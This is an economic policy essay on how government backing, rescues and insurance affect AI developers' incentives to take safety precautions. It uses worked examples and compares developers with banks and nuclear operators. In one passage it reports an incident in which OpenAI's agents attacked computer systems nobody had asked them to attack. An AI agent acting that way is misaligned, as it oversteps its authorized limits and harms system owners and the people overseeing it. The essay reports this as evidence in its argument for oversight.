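The data centre described earlier costs 100, of which bondholders provide 90 and the owners 10. Suppose it is equally likely to be worth 130, if demand for AI grows, or 50, if demand disappoints. Its average value is 90, less than its cost, so it is not worth building. The table leaves out interest.

| | Demand grows | Demand disappoints | Average gain or loss |
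|---|---|---|---|
| Owners | +30 | −10 | +10 |
| Bondholders | 0 | −40 | −20 |
| Whole project | +30 | −50 | −10 |

Bondholders who foresee this will refuse to lend, or will charge so much interest that the owners gain nothing by building. If the government guarantees the bonds, taxpayers bear the average loss of 20 instead, so the bondholders lend at low interest and the owners build.

Lenders who merely expect a rescue would act similarly. Soon after OpenAI's "backstop" remark, Leicht argued in *How To Grow Too Big To Fail* that the company gains more from the impression that it would be rescued than from an actual rescue. Investors and foreign governments are wary of data-centre deals, and would commit money more readily if they thought Washington would back OpenAI.

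Leicht also doubted that a rescue would come. The government saved carmakers in 2009 to protect jobs and Lockheed in 1971 for its military value, but OpenAI employs few people, and a crash would make it harder to argue that AI was vital to the country. Leicht gave no figures on what investors believe. The price of insuring CoreWeave's debt in November 2026 suggests that its lenders were far from sure of a rescue.

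An empty data centre loses money but does not injure anyone. Cheap debt endangers the public if it lets developers train more capable models, or release them sooner, than their safety work can support. More computing power does not necessarily have that effect, because developers use much of it to answer customers' ordinary requests and some of it for safety tests.

### A developer that can lose only 100

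Suppose a developer is worth 100 and has a 2 percent chance of causing an accident that does 1,000 of harm to other people. A precaution, such as several more months of testing, would halve that chance and so prevent 10 of harm on average. But the owners can lose no more than the 100 their company is worth, so the precaution saves them only 1 on average. The company is judgment-proof, meaning that its assets are too small to pay for the harm it causes.

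Government backing can change both what the company is worth and what its owners keep after an accident. The precaution saves the owners

fall in the chance of an accident × (value of the company − what the owners keep after an accident)

| Government policy | Value of the company | Owners keep after an accident | Saving to owners from the precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| No backing | 100 | 0 | 1.0 |
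| Rescue after an accident | 100 | 60 | 0.4 |
| Support that raises the company's value, but no rescue | 150 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Both | 150 | 60 | 0.9 |

The rescue changes the owners' decision only if the precaution costs between 0.4 and 1. With or without a rescue, they would take a cheaper precaution and refuse a more expensive one. If cheap loans or government contracts instead raise the company's value to 150, and an accident still wipes out the owners, they will pay up to 1.5 for the precaution. Like a bank with a valuable charter, they become more careful because they have more to lose.

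The public would gain from the precaution whenever it costs less than 10, but the owners ignore most of that gain in every row of the table. In this example, the company's limited ability to pay distorts the owners' choice far more than the expected rescue does.

Backing can still increase the total harm by making the developer bigger. Suppose the support that raises its value to 150 also lets it train half as many models again, and that the chance of an accident rises in proportion, to 3 percent without the precaution and 1.5 percent with it. The precaution now saves the owners 2.25. If it costs the same as before, the average harm to the public is as follows:

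| Cost of the precaution | Average harm without backing | Average harm with backing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 10 | 15 |
| 1.2 | 20 | 15 |
| 5 | 20 | 30 |

In the middle row, backing persuades the owners to take a precaution they would otherwise refuse, and the harm falls. In the other two rows, the owners make the same choice with or without backing, so backing only leads the developer to train more models.

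A guarantee that covers only lenders can also make a developer less careful. If lenders had supplied 40 of the developer's 100 and could see whether it took the precaution, they would accept 0.4 less in interest from a careful developer. The precaution would then save the owners 0.6 directly and 0.4 in interest. A debt guarantee removes the interest discount, so the owners would save only 0.6. But outsiders can seldom judge a developer's safety work, so lenders probably offer little discount for it today.

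### How large the harm might be

Nobody knows how large an accident would be compared with the company that caused it. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) tested whether leading developers could pay damages of $20 billion, roughly the most that private insurers would cover. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could, many smaller companies could not, and for OpenAI and Anthropic it depended on whether investors would put in more money after an accident. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which insures AI products and could gain from wider use of insurance, although it did not fund the research.

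Both companies have since become much more valuable. Open Markets Institute's *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, a 2026 report by Matthew Scherer, put OpenAI at $840 billion and Anthropic at $380 billion. Damages of $20 billion would be about 2 percent of OpenAI's value and 5 percent of Anthropic's. However, a company's valuation is not cash that victims can collect, and it would probably fall after a serious accident.

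The answer is different for larger disasters. Friedman, in *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, cites an estimate that the Covid-19 pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion, which is 19 times OpenAI's value and 42 times Anthropic's, and warns that someone might use AI to spread a worse virus. Friedman therefore treats developers' inability to pay for the harm they cause as a central reason why they spend too little on safety, while Trout thinks competition matters more. They disagree largely because they have different sizes of accident in mind. The worked example, with harm of ten times the company's value, describes only the worst accidents.

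### When a company fears running out of money

Developers also have to survive long enough to profit from being careful. Trout draws on a 2017 model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric, in which a company can fail either because it earns too little or because it owes damages for an accident. A company that mainly fears damages may take more care than society needs, while one that mainly fears running out of money takes less care than would be expected from its limited ability to pay damages. Trout thinks many AI start-ups mainly fear running out of money, because falling behind a rival is a more immediate danger to them than a rare disaster.

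To include this fear in the worked example, suppose the precaution costs 0.7 and also delays a new model, which adds half a percentage point to the chance that investors lose patience and the company fails. That extra risk costs the owners 0.5, so they refuse to spend 1.2 in total to save 1. If the government promised to keep the company alive through a funding shortage, but not after an accident, the cost would fall to 0.7 and they would take the precaution. Cordella and Levy Yeyati use the same logic to argue for rescuing banks only from national crises.

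Such a promise would be hard to limit. Investors might withdraw because a model had caused harm, and officials would then have to decide which kind of failure it was. The promise would also not end the race between developers. Even if every developer had the same protection, each could still lose customers by waiting while others released new models.

### Charity hazard

Governments help after disasters even when no law obliges them to. Trout uses the term "charity hazard" for cases where people and companies take less care because they expect such help and do not pay for it in advance. For this to apply to AI developers, an accident must be large enough to bring an emergency response, and officials must think the industry important enough to the economy or national security to support it afterwards. Trout considers the first condition met until experts can rule out more of the catastrophes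 they fear, such as an attack with a biological weapon or the failure of critical infrastructure. The second looks more likely as administrations of both parties come to treat AI as vital.

Even without a bailout, the government might help by containing the damage, supporting the victims, or giving the developer loans and contracts so it can recover. Each is a hidden subsidy if the developer does not pay for it. Suppose that after the accident in the example the government pays 950 of the victims' 1,000 and gives up any claim against the developer. The developer then owes 50 instead of losing everything, and the precaution saves its owners only 0.5. If the government instead pays the victims and later recovers the money from the developer, victims are still paid quickly and the developer's caution is not weakened in this way.

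Trout looked briefly at the *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill of 2010 and found that the companies responsible relied on the government's emergency services and money, but had to repay much of the cost. An oil spill is only a rough guide, because BP could afford very large damages, and Congress was more generous to the airlines after September 2001.

A disaster can also turn the public and regulators against an industry. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, Japan shut nearly all its reactors for several years. Trout argues that the more likely such a backlash is, the less reason we have to worry about a bailout. But a government can bail out an industry and also regulate it more strictly, as the United States did when it rescued banks in 2008 and tightened their rules in 2010.

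A backlash also gives a judgment-proof company only a limited incentive to be careful. In the worked example, it could take away the 60 that a rescue would have left the owners, and so raise what they save by taking the precaution from 0.4 to 1. The saving could not rise further, because the owners would have nothing more to lose. Rival developers and their customers would bear the rest of the backlash's cost.

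### Testing the comparison with banks

AI developers have no insured depositors. A bank can raise $95 of every $100 from depositors who do not care how it lends because their money is insured, while a developer has to persuade shareholders and lenders who can lose their money. Deposit insurance gives a bank's shareholders an option to keep the gains from risky lending and leave large losses to the insurer, and developers have no direct equivalent. A developer's lenders can stop lending, but it cannot face a run by depositors.

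The public is the closest equivalent in AI to a bank's depositors. Depositors in an uninsured bank bear its losses once its capital is gone, just as victims bear the harm that an AI developer cannot pay for. But depositors choose their bank and can leave it, while someone who loses electricity in a cyberattack may never have used the AI model that caused it. Moral hazard therefore exists for developers even if the government promises them nothing.

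A bank also cannot lose more on its loans than it has lent, although a wave of bank failures can do much wider economic damage. An AI developer can cause harm many times greater than everything it owns, and some of that harm, such as deaths, cannot be undone. Early closure is less useful for developers because they may be at their most profitable just before an accident, whereas failing banks usually weaken for years and regulators can close them before their capital is gone.

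There is also much less evidence about AI developers than about banks. Correia, Luck and Verner had more than 37,000 banks to study, and Calomiris and Jaremski could compare insured and uninsured banks in the same towns. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that three companies supply the models behind more than 80 percent of AI deployments. The length of task that AI agents can complete is doubling about every four months, so records of past losses soon go out of date. The worst incidents are also becoming more serious. In 2022 a typical example was a chatbot that invented a refund policy, but by 2025 families were suing over deaths. Researchers could not use such a record to estimate how much a government guarantee changes the chance of a catastrophe.

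Having so few developers makes some forms of control easier, since each can watch the others, as the members of Indiana's mutual guarantee system did. But it also makes them more likely to fail together, which is when a government finds it hardest to refuse a rescue. A fault in one widely used model can affect thousands of customers at once, and developers use similar methods and depend on many of the same investors. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) describes an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, adds that similar but less severe incidents had occurred across the industry, including at Anthropic.

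Scherer argues that technology companies are not like banks, and that their collapse would not spread as far through the financial system. This is persuasive for AI developers, because a household that loses access to a chatbot can still pay its bills. It is less persuasive for the companies that borrow to build data centres, because their defaults could cause their lenders to fail too.

The reasoning about bank owners applies to AI developers better than the measurements do. Owners of a bank or an AI developer have less reason to prevent a disaster if they will keep something afterward, and more reason to be careful if they expect valuable future profits. But we cannot tell from the banking record which effect would be larger at an AI developer.

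### If the regulator owns shares

A government that took stakes in AI developers would own part of the companies whose safety it regulates. Suppose it owns 5 percent of the developer in the example and can order a precaution that costs 3. The order would prevent 10 of public harm. It would also reduce the company's value by 2, because the owners would spend 3 and save 1, so the government's shares would lose only 0.1. Officials who counted every cost and benefit would still give the order.

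Officials may not count all the effects of a safety precaution. They can see a fall in the developer's share price the same day, but they cannot see the accident that the precaution prevented. If ministers have praised the government's investment in the developer for its profits, a regulator who reduces those profits may face pressure to be lenient. The Federal Home Loan Bank Board had a similar conflict in the 1980s, when it was supposed to both promote home lending and supervise the thrifts that made the loans.

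The conflict would also depend on which developers the government held shares in. If it held shares in only one or two, it might favour them over their rivals in contracts and safety rules. Equal stakes in all developers would remove that temptation, but the government would then profit from lenient rules for the whole industry. It could reduce the problem by putting the shares in a separate fund that could not vote them and forbidding the regulator to consider their value. Owning shares might give officials more information about a company, but Congress could give safety inspectors the same access without the government owning any.

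### What the proposed remedies would change

People have proposed several ways to limit bailouts or make developers more careful. The table applies them to the developer worth 100. For shared liability, it assumes five developers of equal size.

| Remedy | Developer's own saving from the precaution | What the remedy depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Pledge not to rescue | 1 | Officials keeping their word in a crisis |
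| Compulsory public insurance, priced by risk | Up to 10 | Good estimates of the risk |
| Liability shared among developers | 1, plus 1 for each of four rivals | Rivals being able to demand the precaution |
| Public takeover that leaves owners nothing | 1 | Officials refusing to compensate the owners |
| Resident evaluators | No direct change | Somebody acting on what they find |

A pledge not to rescue developers can at best raise the owners' saving from 0.4 back to 1. It would still protect taxpayers if investors believed it. Leicht thinks the White House's denials after the "backstop" remark made a later rescue politically harder, so such statements may have some effect even though they are not binding. But Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, argues that a government cannot credibly promise to refuse help to a critical industry or to the victims of a major disaster.

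Trout instead proposes charging for that help in advance. Any developer training a model above a certain size would have to buy government cover and pay a fee for each training run. In the worked example, a fee equal to the average harm would be 20 without the precaution and 10 with it, so taking the precaution would save the developer the full 10.

To set the fee, the government would survey experts, including the developers, using a scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. The method rewards people whose answers are more common than the group predicted. If experts expect 20 percent of their colleagues to call a disaster likely, and 30 percent do, everyone who gave that answer earns a reward. In theory, each expert does best by answering honestly if most of the others do. Developers would still want a low fee, so the government could ignore a developer's own answers when setting that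 developer's fee.

This method can collect what experts know, but it cannot correct a mistake most of them share. If they put the risk at a fifth of its true level, the precaution would save the developer only 2. Governments have also priced risk badly in simpler cases, as the FDIC did with its flat premiums. When the government insured nuclear plants against very large accidents, it based the fee on a plant's maximum power, so an operator could not lower the fee by running the plant more safely. The insurance could never pay out for a disaster that threatened human survival, so the fee would work only as a tax on taking the risk.

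Trout would spend the fees on safety research that developers had chosen to support, with the government adding more to projects that had more supporters. A project's total funding would equal the square of the sum of the square roots of the developers' contributions. If four developers gave $1 million each, the project would receive $16 million, including $12 million from the government. If one developer gave $4 million, the project would receive only that $4 million. The formula would favour research useful to the whole industry, which a single company has little reason to fund.

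Friedman would instead make developers responsible for one another. If one caused a catastrophe and could not pay, the others would have to cover the rest. In the example, the four rivals would pay 100 each, and victims would receive 500 instead of 100. The precaution would then be worth 5 to the five companies together, but still only 1 to the company that has to take it. Friedman expects the others to monitor that company, share safety methods or form a joint insurer. They would need some power to enforce precautions, as the members of Indiana's system had, and competition law could be an obstacle. A disaster that bankrupted all five would also put great pressure on the government to save the industry.

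Friedman would set each company's share by its riskiness, as the FDIC does with premiums, and would judge riskiness by measures such as computing power and revenue from AI. These mostly measure size, so a developer that took the precaution would owe the same share as before. The formula would also need some measure of safety.

Under a 1975 law, American nuclear operators must share the cost of a very large accident, but they pay only after it happens. Trout (2025) points out that they did not create an effective body to police one another until after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. They also founded a mutual insurer, which its members own and pay in advance. It now accepts only members of the policing body and uses that body's inspections to set premiums. Trout would like AI developers to have a similar insurer before a disaster, and thinks the government would have to make membership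 compulsory. The nuclear case suggests that sharing a distant liability is not enough to make competitors supervise each other, though the shock of the accident may have mattered more than how they paid for insurance.

In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Sanders propose that if the two developers fail financially, the government should take them over and run their research as national laboratories, with no golden parachute for executives or investors. That would keep useful technology in operation without rewarding the owners for failure. But Schneier and Sanders do not say whether lenders would be repaid. The government protected every bondholder when it took over Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and people who lend to AI developers might expect the same. The government would also operate the models it regulates, which would be a much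 larger conflict of interest than a 5 percent stake.

Amodei proposes that each leading developer give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Amodei cites bank supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) included such evaluators among five principles for legislation. Anthropic had already begun to give this access to a team from METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess.

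Bank examiners have powers that METR lacks. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time, and that some METR staff have close social ties to people at AI companies. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should police itself, and notes that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to go public when Amodei made his proposal.

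The first results show both the value and the limits of voluntary access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to prevent confidential information from helping other developers. Bank examiners' ratings are secret too, but they go to an agency that can restrict or close the bank. If Congress wants evaluators to do a similar job, it will have to give a public agency the right to see the withheld evidence and the power to delay a model.
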